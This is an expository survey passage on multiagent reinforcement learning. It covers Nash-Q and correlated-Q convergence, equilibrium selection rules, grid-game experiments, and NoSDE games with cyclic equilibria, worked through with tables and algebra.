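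A jump like this does not always prevent convergence. If the true δ is 0.1, the estimates will eventually stay positive and the solver will keep returning BR. Convergence is more likely to fail when the true values are tied, or when the choice of equilibrium affects later estimates of δ, because the solver may then go on switching.

### Bowling's correction

The proof of the 1998 theorem relied on a false lemma, that the update is a contraction (it shrinks the distance between any two sets of Q-tables). Bowling (2000), in *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, gave a counterexample, found the flaw in the lemma's proof and showed that the lemma holds under stronger assumptions. The 2003 theorem requires either that every stage game have a global optimum or that every one have a saddle point, whereas the 1998 theorem allowed a mix of the two.

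A game in which only player 1 has a real choice shows why this matters. Action T gives payoffs (ε, 1) and action B gives (0, 0). If ε is slightly positive, player 1 chooses T, which is a global optimum. If ε is slightly negative, player 1 chooses B, which is a saddle point because player 2 would gain if player 1 deviated. Every game with nonzero ε therefore has a global optimum or a saddle point, yet player 2's value jumps from 1 to 0 when ε goes from positive to negative. No equilibrium selection rule can prevent this jump, because the equilibrium payoffs are unique for every nonzero ε.

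The corrected condition is hard to use because it concerns the tables that arise during learning, which nobody can inspect in advance. Medhin and colleagues call such conditions "difficult to ensure". Two classes of game can satisfy it. In a common-interest game, tables that start identical stay identical, so every stage game has a global optimum. In a two-player zero-sum game, tables that start as negatives of each other stay that way, so every stage game has a saddle point. But friend-Q and foe-Q already handle these classes, with one table per agent and no Nash solver. Whenever the theorem's condition holds, Nash-Q's values for the stage games equal either the largest entry in an agent's own table or its maximin value, which are the friend and foe values. The theorem therefore doesn't cover any case in which the agents need to weigh one another's conflicting payoffs, which was the reason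 for introducing Nash-Q.

Later versions of Nash-Q avoid the condition by fixing the length of the game in advance and keeping a separate table for each time step. The stage games at the last step contain only immediate rewards, so their estimates improve without relying on any other table. The estimates for each earlier step can then improve using those for the step after it. This argument does not need a contraction. The guarantees bound the total the agents could have gained by deviating while they learned. However, the resulting policy is not stationary, because it depends on how many steps remain.

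### Two grid games

Hu and Wellman tested Nash-Q on two games on a 3-by-3 grid. Two agents start in the bottom corners and move at the same time, one cell per step. An agent receives a reward of 100 for reaching its goal. The game ends when either agent reaches its goal, and both receive the reward if they arrive together. If both try to enter the same non-goal cell, they bounce back and lose 1 each. The discount factor is 0.99.

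In the first game, each agent's goal is the top corner diagonally opposite its start. The shortest route takes four moves, so its value from the start is 0.99³ · 100 = 97.0 for each agent. On the first move, agent 1 can go right or up and agent 2 can go left or up. If agent 1 goes right and agent 2 goes left, they collide in the bottom middle cell and have to start again, for a value of −1 + 0.99 · 97.0 = 95.1. The other three combinations all give both agents 97.0. Each of the three is a global optimum, so it does not matter which one the solver picks.

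In the second game, both agents have the same goal, the top middle cell, three moves away. A barrier above each starting cell lets an agent through only half the time. An agent can avoid the barrier by going through the bottom middle cell, but only one agent can occupy that cell at a time. If agent 1 goes right and agent 2 goes up, agent 1 is certain to reach the goal in three moves, so its value is 0.99² · 100 = 98.0. Agent 2 arrives at the same time only if it gets through the barrier on its first attempt, so its value is half that, 49.0. The mirror image, with agent 1 going up and agent 2 going left, is also an equilibrium. In a mixed equilibrium, each agent tries to move to the middle about 97% of the time and has an expected value of about 49.4.

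The abstract of the 2003 paper reports that the stage games that arose during learning violated the theorem's condition in both games. Learning still converged consistently in the first game, which has a unique set of equilibrium joint-action values, but sometimes failed to converge in the second, which has three such sets.

The first game can violate the condition during learning, even though the correct values at the start state satisfy it. Suppose that early in training agent 1 has won once after the opening (right, up), agent 2 has won once after (up, left), and they have collided once after (right, left). The stage game at the start state might then have payoffs (50, 0), (0, 50) and (−1, −1) for these openings, and (0, 0) for (up, up), which they have not tried. This game has neither a global optimum nor a saddle point. With more experience, the payoffs for all the good openings approach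 97.0 for both agents and the conflict disappears.

In the second game the conflict is real, and learning can reinforce it. The following table gives the correct values at the start if both agents expect agent 1 to get the middle cell:

| | Agent 2: left | Agent 2: up |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: right** | 96.0, 47.5 | 98.0, 49.0 |
| **Agent 1: up** | 49.0, 98.0 | 73.3, 61.1 |

A collision reduces agent 1's expected return very little here, because the agent expects to get the middle cell on the next attempt. Going right is therefore better for agent 1 whatever agent 2 does, and (right, up) is the only equilibrium. If both agents expect agent 2 to get the middle cell, the same reasoning makes (up, left) the only equilibrium. In each case, playing the equilibrium reproduces the values that led to it.

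If the agents' solvers selected different equilibria early on, agent 1's tables could settle on the first set of values and agent 2's on the second. Both agents would then head for the middle and collide at every step. The collisions would not correct either agent, because each agent's entry for a collision already combines the loss of 1 with the expectation of winning next time. Nash-Q can therefore fail even after each agent's tables have settled.

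Hu and Wellman also compared Nash-Q with ordinary Q-learning in both games. After training, pairs of Nash-Q agents were more likely to follow a jointly optimal path than pairs of Q-learners. When only one agent used Nash-Q, both agents still did better than two Q-learners. An online version, which balances exploring with using what it has learned, improved performance further. These results show that tracking the other agent's values can help even when the theorem does not apply. Both games are small, though, and in each the agents can reach their goals together.

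### Should a learner play an equilibrium?

Even if Nash-Q always converged, an agent might have no good reason to play its part of the equilibrium. In 2001, Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso proposed judging learning algorithms by two properties. An algorithm is rational if it learns a best response whenever the other agents settle on stationary policies. It is convergent if it settles on a stationary policy itself, usually assuming that the others use the same algorithm or one from a specified class.

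Nash-Q is not rational in this sense. Suppose two drivers play Chicken repeatedly. Driver 1 uses Nash-Q with a solver that returns BL, and driver 2 never swerves. Driver 1 stays on course and gets 0 every time. Its tables correctly record that a crash gives 0 and that swerving would give 2, but they do not record how often driver 2 swerves. Since the equilibrium depends only on the payoffs, driver 1 never changes its behaviour. An ordinary Q-learner would soon find that swerving gives a higher payoff, but against another learner it may never settle.

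Bowling and Veloso wanted both properties in one algorithm. Under their principle, "win or learn fast", an agent changes its policy slowly when it is doing better than expected and quickly when it is doing worse, without computing an equilibrium at each step. They proved that this converges in a class of small one-state games and found that it also worked in a range of Markov games.

In a 2003 survey and a 2007 article, Yoav Shoham, Rob Powers and Trond Grenager objected more broadly that the definition of a Nash equilibrium gives an agent little guidance on what to do when the others may not be playing that equilibrium, or any equilibrium. They argued that researchers had adopted convergence to equilibrium as a goal without deciding what problem it was meant to solve. In their view, an algorithm for controlling a single agent should be judged by the reward it earns against the opponents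 it is likely to meet.

The case for Nash-Q depends partly on who controls the agents. If one designer trains all of them, or wants to compute an equilibrium of a game whose rules are available only through a simulator, the other agents' behaviour is known and Nash-Q has a clear purpose. Shoham and colleagues accepted computing equilibria as a legitimate aim. Nash-Q is less convincing as an account of how independent, self-interested agents learn, because they must agree beforehand on a solver and a rule for selecting among equilibria. The learning rules in *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* are closer to how such agents would learn, since each agent responds to the others' strategies without coordination.

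There is also an argument for playing an equilibrium against opponents who do not compute one but do adapt. Always staying on course fails against a fixed opponent, but if driver 1 does this and driver 2 is an ordinary Q-learner, driver 2 will learn to swerve and driver 1 will get 7.

### A large comparison

Most early experiments were too small to show how often each of these effects matters. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, point out that researchers usually designed these experiments to promote a new algorithm and tested it on a few games against one or two opponents. Their own study paired 11 algorithms in every combination on 600 two-player games, with between 2 and 10 actions per player. Each of the 72,600 matches lasted 100,000 rounds, of which they scored the last 10,000. They scaled all rewards to between 0 and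 1.

Ordinary Q-learning, which ignores the opponent, had the highest average reward, 0.714. An algorithm called RV, which adjusts its action probabilities by comparing its reward with the reward at a Nash equilibrium, averaged 0.710, and the difference was not statistically significant. Both did significantly better than all the others. Choosing actions at random earned 0.480. Q-learning was the best algorithm, or statistically tied with the best, in 10 of the 13 families of games. Minimax-Q did poorly. Whatever algorithm the opponent used, some alternative to minimax-Q earned more on average.

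The study describes Nash-Q but does not test it. The most similar algorithm it tests, "determined", computes all the Nash equilibria, chooses the one with the highest reward for itself and always plays its part in that equilibrium. Two copies often chose different equilibria and earned less than they did against other opponents. Against Q-learning, however, determined was among the best choices, as the argument about stubborn drivers suggests. An algorithm called AWESOME avoids mismatched equilibria by having all copies use the same one, fixed in advance, which in this study was the first that Lemke-Howson found. It also earned less against itself than against others.

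One of the 13 families, the Traveller's Dilemma, shows that equilibrium can be a poor goal. Each player claims a sum of money and both receive the lower claim, with a bonus for whoever made it and a penalty for the other. Both want to claim slightly less than the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to make the lowest claim allowed. Zawadzki and colleagues note that this is one of the worst outcomes of the game. Nearly all the algorithms earned more in matches where they were further from the best response.

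The study's games all have a single state, so an agent can compare actions by their immediate rewards and does not need an equilibrium to value the future. The results are therefore evidence about whether an agent should play an equilibrium, but much weaker evidence about whether equilibrium payoffs make good learning targets. Hu and Wellman's grid games do test those targets, and Nash-Q did better than Q-learning in them. Medhin and colleagues later ran a neural-network learner on a similar grid game. Neither player observed the other's actions or solved a stage game, and the outcomes were comparable to those in the literature.

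## Correlated-Q learning and the choice among equilibria

Nash-Q has two practical problems. Nash equilibria can take a long time to compute, and a game may have several with different payoffs. *Correlated Q-Learning* (Greenwald and Hall, 2003) proposed solving each stage game for a correlated equilibrium instead. This makes computation easier, because a linear program can find one, but it makes the choice among equilibria harder. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, and so is every mixture of two correlated equilibria, so a game has either one correlated equilibrium or infinitely many. The paper therefore gave four rules for choosing among them.

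### The linear program for Chicken

The unknowns are the probabilities σ(TL), σ(TR), σ(BL) and σ(BR) of the four joint actions. Each driver can hear one of two recommendations, and obeying must pay at least as much as disobeying in every case:

Driver 1, told to swerve: 6σ(TL) + 2σ(TR) ≥ 7σ(TL) + 0σ(TR)

Driver 1, told to stay on course: 7σ(BL) + 0σ(BR) ≥ 6σ(BL) + 2σ(BR)

Driver 2, told to swerve: 6σ(TL) + 2σ(BL) ≥ 7σ(TL) + 0σ(BL)

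Driver 2, told to stay on course: 7σ(TR) + 0σ(BR) ≥ 6σ(TR) + 2σ(BR)

The probabilities must also be non-negative and sum to 1. All these conditions are linear, so a standard solver can maximise any linear objective subject to them. In their lecture slides *Multiagent Learning in Games*, Greenwald, Gondek and colleagues (2005) maximise the drivers' total payoff, 12σ(TL) + 9σ(TR) + 9σ(BL).

This program can be solved by hand. A crash adds nothing to the total and tightens the conditions, so σ(BR) = 0. TL has the highest total, but the first condition simplifies to σ(TL) ≤ 2σ(TR) and the third to σ(TL) ≤ 2σ(BL). These conditions limit σ(TL) to 1/2, and at that limit TR and BL must have 1/4 each. The expected total is 12/2 + 9/4 + 9/4 = 10.5, or 5.25 for each driver. At this solution, a driver told to swerve expects 14/3 whether it obeys or not, so any more weight on TL would make it disobey.

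The table compares these values with those of the earlier algorithms. The last column gives what the drivers receive if both act on their values and, for Nash-Q and correlated-Q, use the same equilibrium.

| Algorithm | Values of the state | Payoffs received |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend-Q** | 7, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Foe-Q** | 2, 2 | 6, 6 |
| **Nash-Q, at BL** | 7, 2 | 7, 2 |
| **Nash-Q, at the mixed equilibrium** | 4.67, 4.67 | 4.67, 4.67 |
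| **Correlated-Q, largest total** | 5.25, 5.25 | 5.25, 5.25 |

Friend-Q and foe-Q give the drivers values that differ from what they receive. The Nash and correlated values are accurate, and the correlated equilibrium gives the drivers a higher total value than any of the three Nash equilibria. With a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, each driver's target is 1 + 0.9 · 5.25 = 5.725.

### Four selection rules

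Maximising the total is one of the four rules, which Greenwald and Hall named after political positions:

- The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the agents' expected payoffs.
- The egalitarian rule maximises the payoff of the agent that gets least.
- The republican rule maximises the payoff of the agent that gets most.
- Under the libertarian rule, each agent finds the correlated equilibrium that is best for itself and plays its own part in it.

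The egalitarian rule also needs only one linear program, which maximises an extra variable m under the condition that every agent's payoff is at least m. For the republican rule, the solver maximises each agent's payoff in a separate program and keeps the solution with the highest result.

In Chicken, the egalitarian rule gives the same answer as the utilitarian one, because no correlated equilibrium has a total payoff above 10.5, so none can give both drivers more than 5.25. Under the republican rule, the highest payoff is 7, which driver 1 gets at BL and driver 2 gets at TR, and the rule doesn't choose between the two outcomes. Under the libertarian rule, driver 1 aims for BL and driver 2 for TR, so both stay on course and crash. Friend-Q fails in the same way, although here each driver is aiming for an equilibrium.

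These rules do not always give each agent a unique equilibrium value, although Albrecht and colleagues write that they do. The utilitarian rule fixes the total but not how the agents share it. Suppose two friends want to meet at a café or a park. The first gets 2 at the café and 1 at the park, the second gets the reverse, and both get 0 if they miss each other. Every mixture of the two meetings is a correlated equilibrium with a total of 3, so the first friend's value could be anything from 1 to 2. Similarly, the egalitarian rule fixes only the lowest payoff, and the republican rule only the highest. The libertarian rule does fix a value for each agent, but the values may be incompatible, as in Chicken.

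This ambiguity also arises in applications. *Correlated Equilibria in Competitive Staff Selection Problem* applies the rules to a multi-stage hiring game and finds that the utilitarian values are not unique even with two stages. A solver that works backwards and picks a utilitarian equilibrium at each stage may therefore miss the best equilibrium for the whole game. In the same game, the equilibrium best for one player satisfies the republican rule, and by symmetry so does the one best for the other.

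Even when every agent's value is unique, there may be more than one equilibrium policy. For the two people on the narrow path, the value is 10 under every rule, but the equilibrium can use either side or any mixture of the two. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses Nash-Q with a stricter rule, which selects the equilibrium with the highest total value and breaks ties in favour of the highest minimum. This rule still can't choose between the café and the park, or between left and right. According to the paper, a learner can keep switching between equilibria with equal payoffs, so converging values do not guarantee that the agents will complete their tasks with the required probability.

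The rules also don't remove all the jumps in value that undermine Nash-Q's convergence. The café-and-park game has the same payoffs as the game in which a tiny change moved player 1's Nash value from 2 to 1, and the utilitarian rule produces the same jump. The egalitarian rule avoids it by mixing the two places almost equally, which keeps both players' values near 1.5. But no rule can prevent a jump when the equilibrium payoffs are unique.

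### Selection by the solver

When a selection rule leaves a tie, the solution chosen depends on the software. In the café and park example, the simplex method moves between corners of the set of solutions and returns one meeting place with certainty, while an interior-point method approaches the solutions from inside that set and returns an even mixture. Two agents could therefore apply the utilitarian rule correctly to identical tables and still compute different targets.

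Leal (2026), in *Which Nash Equilibrium?*, studied this kind of accidental selection in two-player zero-sum games, where all equilibria have the same value. Leal ran six algorithms on six small games, working out every Nash equilibrium beforehand. In one game, the first player has three actions, the last of which is a safe action that earns the value of the game whatever the opponent does. Any strategy that plays the three with probabilities p, 2p and 1 − 3p is optimal, for p between 0 and 1/3. Four of the algorithms converged, each to a different strategy:

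| Algorithm | p | Probability of the safe action |
|---|---|---|
| **R-NaD** | 0.218 | 0.346 |
| **CFR⁺** | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| **CFR** | 0.293 | 0.121 |
| **Fictitious play** | 0.332 | 0.004 |

Regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD) pulls its policy towards a reference policy during training and returns the final policy. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), its variant CFR⁺ and fictitious play return policies averaged over the whole run. CFR and CFR⁺ shift probability towards actions that would have earned more in earlier rounds, while fictitious play plays a best response to the opponent's average play so far.

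R-NaD's answer is the equilibrium with the highest entropy, roughly the one that spreads its probabilities as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow. Leal also generated 180 random games with safe actions, and R-NaD and CFR⁺ both converged in 162 of them. R-NaD reached the highest-entropy equilibrium in all 162, whereas CFR⁺ reached one with lower entropy in 94% of them. In the game above, raising the number of CFR⁺ iterations from 2,000 to 200,000 moved p from 0.272 to 0.283, further from R-NaD's answer. Which equilibrium R-NaD reaches depends on its starting policy. In Kuhn poker, a simplified poker game, it reached a different exact equilibrium when it started from a biased policy instead of a uniform one.

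These differences do not affect a zero-sum learner's targets or change its payoff against an optimal opponent. Against flawed opponents, Leal found a gap between the R-NaD and CFR⁺ equilibria of at most 0.018 in Kuhn poker and less than 0.01 in the matrix games tested. The Kuhn gap is small in absolute terms but about a third of the size of the game's value, −1/18. In a general-sum game, the targets can change with the equilibrium the solver happens to return. In Chicken, for example, Lemke-Howson returns TR or BL depending on where it starts.

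### The grid games

Greenwald and Hall tested correlated-Q on Hu and Wellman's two grid games and on a third, a multi-state version of Chicken. After training, each pair of agents played repeatedly for 10,000 moves. The table gives the agents' average scores. An entry of −10⁴ means the pair kept colliding and never finished a game.

| Algorithm | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Q-learning** | 100, 100 | 49, 100 | 100, 125 |
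| **Foe-Q** | 0, 0 | 67, 68 | 120, 120 |
| **Friend-Q** | −10⁴, −10⁴ | −10⁴, −10⁴ | −10⁴, −10⁴ |
| **Correlated-Q, utilitarian** | 100, 100 | 50, 100 | 116, 116 |
| **Correlated-Q, egalitarian** | 100, 100 | 51, 100 | 117, 117 |
| **Correlated-Q, republican** | 100, 100 | 100, 49 | 125, 100 |
| **Correlated-Q, libertarian** | 100, 100 | 100, 51 | −10⁴, −10⁴ |

In game 1, foe-Q values each agent's moves as if the other agent will always block it. All moves therefore have the same value, and neither agent ever reaches its goal.

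Friend-Q fails in game 1 for a different reason. Its values there are correct, but three openings are equally good for both agents, and the agents may choose different ones. If agent 1 chooses the opening in which it goes through the middle and agent 2 goes up, while agent 2 chooses the reverse, both go through the middle and collide. Both tables already contain the correct value for a collision, so the agents learn nothing from it. They return to their starting cells and make the same choices again.

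Correlated-Q avoids this by drawing one joint action for both agents. The two algorithms' values are the same in game 1, so correlated-Q's advantage over friend-Q there comes entirely from how the agents choose their actions. Friend-Q would also have scored 100, 100 if it had drawn one joint action for both agents.

Game 3 follows the pattern of the small Chicken game. The foe-Q agents both give way and do better than any correlated-Q pair, but a self-interested agent would not keep to that outcome. The libertarian agents collide. The utilitarian score is almost exactly the 116.25 expected from the linear program's solution, which puts half the weight on an outcome worth 120 to each agent and a quarter each on outcomes worth 125 and 100.

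The scores are weak evidence that correlated-Q improves on ordinary Q-learning. Q-learning did as well as correlated-Q in game 1 and almost as well in game 2. In game 3, Q-learning's total was 225, compared with 232 for the utilitarian rule, although Q-learning divided the points less evenly.

Some of the selection rules also did less well in a later test. In *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning With Unshared Value Functions*, Hu, Gao and An (2014) ran all four variants 50 times on modified versions of games 1 and 2, with 50,000 games per run. In game 1, the utilitarian and republican variants learned the shortest route of four steps. The egalitarian agents settled at about 4.5 steps, and the libertarian agents got worse towards the end of training. In game 2, only the republican variant came close to the best result. Most variants failed to reach the best values in either of two new three-agent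 games. Hu and colleagues suggest that agents sometimes drew conflicting random actions and that multiple equilibria made learning unstable. Greenwald and colleagues had already found that the egalitarian rule ended in a cycle of policies when they computed values by repeated sweeps of game 1.

### Soccer

Greenwald and Hall also used a small version of Littman's soccer game. Correlated-Q learned the same values as foe-Q, as it should in a two-player zero-sum game. Let v be the value of the stage game to agent 1. In any correlated equilibrium, agent 1 could ignore its recommendations and play its maximin strategy, so its payoff is at least v. Agent 2's payoff is likewise at least −v. Since the payoffs sum to zero, agent 1 gets exactly v, whichever equilibrium the solver returns.

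Ordinary Q-learning kept oscillating in soccer, and its value changes shrank only because the learning rate did. At the state that Greenwald and Hall examined, both players have to randomise in equilibrium, but a Q-learner chooses the action with the highest value. When one player settles on an action, the other learns to counter it, which changes the values again. Soccer is better evidence than the grid games for the benefit of solving the stage game, but minimax-Q could already handle soccer with one table and a simpler linear program.

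### The mediator

The value of 5.25 in Chicken is correct only if someone coordinates the drivers. Albrecht and colleagues point out that a correlated equilibrium may not break down into separate policies for the agents. Each agent could independently draw a joint action from the equilibrium and play its part, but this loses the correlation. To preserve it, a central mechanism has to draw one joint action and send each agent its part.

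In the utilitarian equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 3/4. If the drivers draw their actions separately, they crash 1/16 of the time and each expects a payoff of 81/16, or about 5.06, although their targets still use 5.25. A driver told to swerve would also do better to disobey, because against an opponent who swerves independently with probability 3/4, staying on course is worth 5.25 and swerving is worth 5.

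Giving the drivers the same random number generator would restore the correlation, but each driver could then see the other's recommendation. When the draw is TL, driver 1 would know that driver 2 will swerve and would stay on course to get 7. This doesn't matter if one designer controls both drivers and can make them obey. For self-interested drivers, the mediator has to keep each recommendation private. If both drivers can see the draw, only mixtures of Nash equilibria give neither driver a reason to disobey, and the highest total among those is 9.33, compared with 10.5 with private recommendations.

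As in Nash-Q, the drivers need a common set of Q-tables. Hu and colleagues object that agents may want to keep their values private and that distributed systems may not be able to share them. The libertarian rule is the only one of the four that works without central coordination of play, but each agent still needs everyone's values to compute the correlated equilibria.

### Choosing without shared tables

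Hu and colleagues' alternative is negotiation-based Q-learning, in which agents keep their values private but ask one another whether particular joint actions are acceptable. They list the deterministic Nash equilibria and the joint actions that give each agent at least as much as some such equilibrium would. Each agent then proposes its favourite from the list, and they adopt the first proposal sent. In Chicken, TL, TR and BL all make the list, but driver 1 proposes BL and driver 2 proposes TR, so whichever driver proposes first gets 7. Only this method played stably in the three-agent grid games. It has no convergence proof, and its good scores do not show that it learned an equilibrium, because the list can include joint actions from which an agent would gain by deviating.

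*Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) avoids both negotiation and shared tables in symmetric games, where swapping the agents' actions swaps their payoffs. In each state, each agent stores one value per action, for the case where every agent takes that action. It updates its table only when it learns that all the agents took the same action. The update target uses the largest of these values in the next state. Because this is an ordinary maximum, the usual convergence proof applies, and all the agents' tables converge to the same values.

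In Chicken, Kant-Q compares 6 for everyone swerving with 0 for everyone staying on course, so both drivers swerve and get 6. This is more than the 5.25 each would get in the best correlated equilibrium, but either driver could get 7 by staying on course while the other swerves, and Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that the method is vulnerable to defection. In their experiments, it learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where friend-Q defects, and sustained a simulated fishery with up to 200 agents. Large groups need shared exploration, because agents exploring separately would rarely all choose the same action.

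Kant-Q also can't represent an outcome that requires the players to take different actions. For example, two people at a narrow door might get 2 and 1 if one goes first, but 0 each if both go or both wait. Kant-Q evaluates only the cases where both do the same thing, so all its options are worth 0.

Learning can also select an equilibrium without an explicit selection rule. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) links how individual agents explore to a form of max-min selection in discounted Markov games, and uses this link to explain why learning algorithms may keep colluding even though nobody chose collusion as an objective.

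### What is proved about convergence

In *Correlated Q-Learning*, a technical report that extends the 2003 paper, Greenwald, Hall and Zinkevich (2005) proved that certain variants of correlated-Q converge to stationary correlated equilibria in zero-sum and common-interest games. The two-player zero-sum result holds because, as in soccer, the payoff at any correlated equilibrium is the maximin value, so the update is the same as minimax-Q's.

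Common-interest games need a selection rule. Suppose two typists get 5 each if both learn one keyboard layout, 4 each if both learn another, and 0 if they learn different ones. Both matching choices are equilibria, and a solver without such a rule could return either. Because all agents have the same payoff, maximising their sum, minimum or maximum always selects the largest entry in the table. The update is then the same as friend-Q's, which converges.

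Like Nash-Q's theorem, these proofs cover only games that friend-Q and foe-Q already handle. Greenwald and Hall saw correlated-Q converge in their general-sum experiments but did not prove that it does so in general, and Albrecht and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no conditions for general convergence were known. Greenwald and Zinkevich (2005), in *A Direct Proof of the Existense of Correlated Equilibrium Policies*, showed that stationary correlated equilibria exist in general-sum Markov games, so the difficulty is in finding them. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, constructed games in which repeatedly solving the stage games cannot find a stationary equilibrium, no matter which rule selects among the stage games' equilibria.

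## Why joint-action values can fail to determine an equilibrium

In 2005, Zinkevich and colleagues constructed games in which even the exact joint-action values of an equilibrium contain too little information to work out the equilibrium policy. No selection rule can therefore make Nash-Q and correlated-Q work in general.

### A game of keeping and sending

Each of these games has two players and two states. Only player 1 acts in state 1, and only player 2 acts in state 2. The player to move has at most two actions, and each action leads to a known next state. Unusually, these games have no stationary deterministic equilibrium, so Zinkevich and colleagues named them NoSDE games (pronounced "nasty").

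In the example, the player to move can keep the turn, which leaves the game in the same state, or send it to the other player. The discount factor is 3/4.

| State | Action | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (player 1 moves)** | Keep | 1 | 0 |
| | Send | 0 | 3 |
| **2 (player 2 moves)** | Keep | 3 | 1 |
| | Send | 0 | 0 |

Suppose player 2 always keeps. Player 1 should send, because waiting in state 2 is worth 3/(1 − 3/4) = 12, or 9 when discounted by one step, while keeping forever is worth 4. But if player 1 always sends, player 2 should send too, since passing the turn back and forth is worth about 5.14 to player 2 and keeping is worth 4. Player 1 earns nothing when both send, so player 1 should switch to keeping. Once player 1 keeps, player 2 earns nothing after sending, so player 2 should go back to keeping, and the cycle repeats.

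A stationary equilibrium must therefore include randomized actions. This is surprising because, unlike in Littman's soccer game, the players take turns and see everything, so no player can bluff another.

### Solving for the equilibrium

Every NoSDE game has exactly one stationary equilibrium, which we can find in the example with a little algebra. Player 1 will randomise in state 1 only if keeping and sending are worth the same. Keeping gives V_1(1) = 1 + ¾V_1(1), so V_1(1) = 4. Sending gives no immediate reward and leads to state 2, so ¾V_1(2) must also be 4, which makes V_1(2) = 16/3.

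Player 2's behaviour in state 2 has to produce that value. If player 2 keeps, player 1 expects 3 + ¾ · 16/3 = 7. If player 2 sends, player 1 expects ¾ · 4 = 3. Let p be the probability that player 2 sends. Then

7(1 − p) + 3p = 16/3, so p = 5/12

The same reasoning from player 2's side gives V_2(2) = 4 and V_2(1) = 16/3. In state 1, player 2 expects 6 if player 1 sends and 4 if player 1 keeps, so player 1 must send with probability 2/3.

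These are the joint-action values at the equilibrium, with player 1's value first:

| | Keep | Send |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 (player 1 moves)** | 4, 4 | 4, 6 |
| **State 2 (player 2 moves)** | 7, 4 | 3, 4 |

In state 2, player 2 gets 4 whether it keeps or sends, so every mix of the two is an equilibrium of that stage game, and nothing in its payoffs singles out 5/12. Chicken also has a mixed equilibrium in which each driver is indifferent, but both drivers choose in the same stage game, so a solver can calculate driver 2's probabilities from driver 1's payoffs. In the NoSDE game, player 2's probabilities have to make player 1 indifferent in state 1, and the stage game at state 2 does not include player 1's choice.

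A stationary equilibrium plays an equilibrium of each stage game built from its own values, but those values may not be enough to recover it. Many policies are equilibria of these two stage games, and only one would generate the values in the table.

Value iteration (repeated sweeps over a known game) can therefore move away from the equilibrium even if it starts with the exact equilibrium values. The utilitarian rule chooses sending in state 1, where the players' values total 10 instead of 8, and keeping in state 2, where they total 11 instead of 7. Keeping in state 2 raises player 1's value for that state from 16/3 to 7. In the next sweep, sending in state 1 is worth 5.25 to player 1 and keeping is still worth 4, so player 1 is no longer indifferent between them.

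### Different games with the same values

*Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) uses a small change to the rewards to show that no rule can break the ties correctly. Player 1 now receives x instead of 0 for sending in state 1, and 3 + x instead of 3 when player 2 keeps in state 2. Player 2's rewards stay the same.

For any x between −1 and 7/4, the result is another NoSDE game, and all eight joint-action values at its equilibrium are the same as before. Player 1's value for state 2 falls to 16/3 − 4x/3, which cancels the extra reward in both entries. But player 2 must send with probability 5/12 + x/3 to produce this lower value. At x = 1, player 2 sends with probability 3/4 instead of 5/12, although the joint-action values are identical in the two games.

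A rule that uses only the joint-action values gives the same answer for every x, so it can be right for at most one of these games. The general theorem is that every NoSDE game has a counterpart with the same equilibrium joint-action values but a different equilibrium policy and different state values.

The state values contain the missing information. If the learner knows that V_1(2) is 4, it can solve 7 − 4p = 4 and get p = 3/4. Zinkevich and colleagues remark in a footnote that keeping state values as well as joint-action values might avoid the problem, but they knew of no algorithm that did so.

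Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford (2022), in *The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games*, later gave this idea some support. In any turn-taking game, a linear program can recover a policy close to an equilibrium from the equilibrium state values. When players move simultaneously, however, a Nash equilibrium must still be computed in each state, even if the state values are known.

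The learner also needs a way to find the correct state values. The shared update calculates them from the joint-action values using the same rule that cannot break the ties, so storing its results adds no information. Jin and colleagues instead try every combination of state values on a fine grid. Their method's running time grows exponentially with the number of players times the number of states, so it is practical only for very small games.

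### Which rules the result covers

The theorem applies to any rule that takes the joint-action values and returns a Nash or correlated equilibrium of each stage game. This includes Nash-Q's rule, whichever solver it uses, and correlated-Q's utilitarian, egalitarian and republican rules. In a turn-taking game, all of these rules choose the action with the higher value for the player to move, unless there is a tie. Replacing Nash equilibria with correlated ones doesn't help, because the only stationary equilibrium of a NoSDE game is also its only stationary correlated equilibrium.

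Two further theorems show that value iteration can fail to converge to the equilibrium state values. With the utilitarian rule, it fails in every NoSDE game, whatever the starting values. In the keep-or-send example, it fails with every rule in the class if all values start at zero. Value iteration uses the exact rewards and transitions, so sampling noise and poor exploration cannot cause these failures.

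Friend-Q and foe-Q are outside this class because they do not return equilibria of the stage games. Their values converge in NoSDE games, but the resulting policies are wrong. In the example, a friend-Q player 1 sends, expecting player 2 to keep forever. A friend-Q player 2 also sends, expecting player 1 to send the turn straight back. Player 1 ends up with nothing, although keeping would be worth 4. Two foe-Q players both keep, because each expects the worst if it gives up the turn. Player 1 then gets 4 but could get 9 by sending, since player 2 never sends the turn back.

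### Cyclic equilibria

In the example, value iteration starting from zero soon cycles through the same five policies in a fixed order instead of settling on one. Zinkevich and colleagues proposed treating the whole cycle as the solution.

A cyclic policy is a finite list of stationary policies that the players follow in rotation, one per time step. Each position in the list has its own joint-action values, calculated on the assumption that play continues with the next policy in the rotation. The cycle is an equilibrium if, at every position and in every state, the players' actions form an equilibrium of the stage game built from that position's values. A stationary equilibrium is a cycle of length one. A cyclic policy depends only on the time step and the current state, unlike tit-for-tat, in which a player copies the other's last move.

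The table shows the example's cycle in order of play, with the settled values for the player to move.

| Step | Player 1 in state 1 | Worth of keep, send | Player 2 in state 2 | Worth of keep, send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Keep | 5.19, 5.13 | Keep | 4.37, 2.62 |
| **2** | Keep | 5.59, 3.84 | Keep | 4.49, 3.49 |
| **3** | Keep | 6.12, 3.43 | Send | 4.53, 4.66 |
| **4** | Send | 5.57, 6.82 | Send | 4.21, 4.71 |
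| **5** | Send | 4.89, 6.10 | Keep | 4.28, 1.96 |

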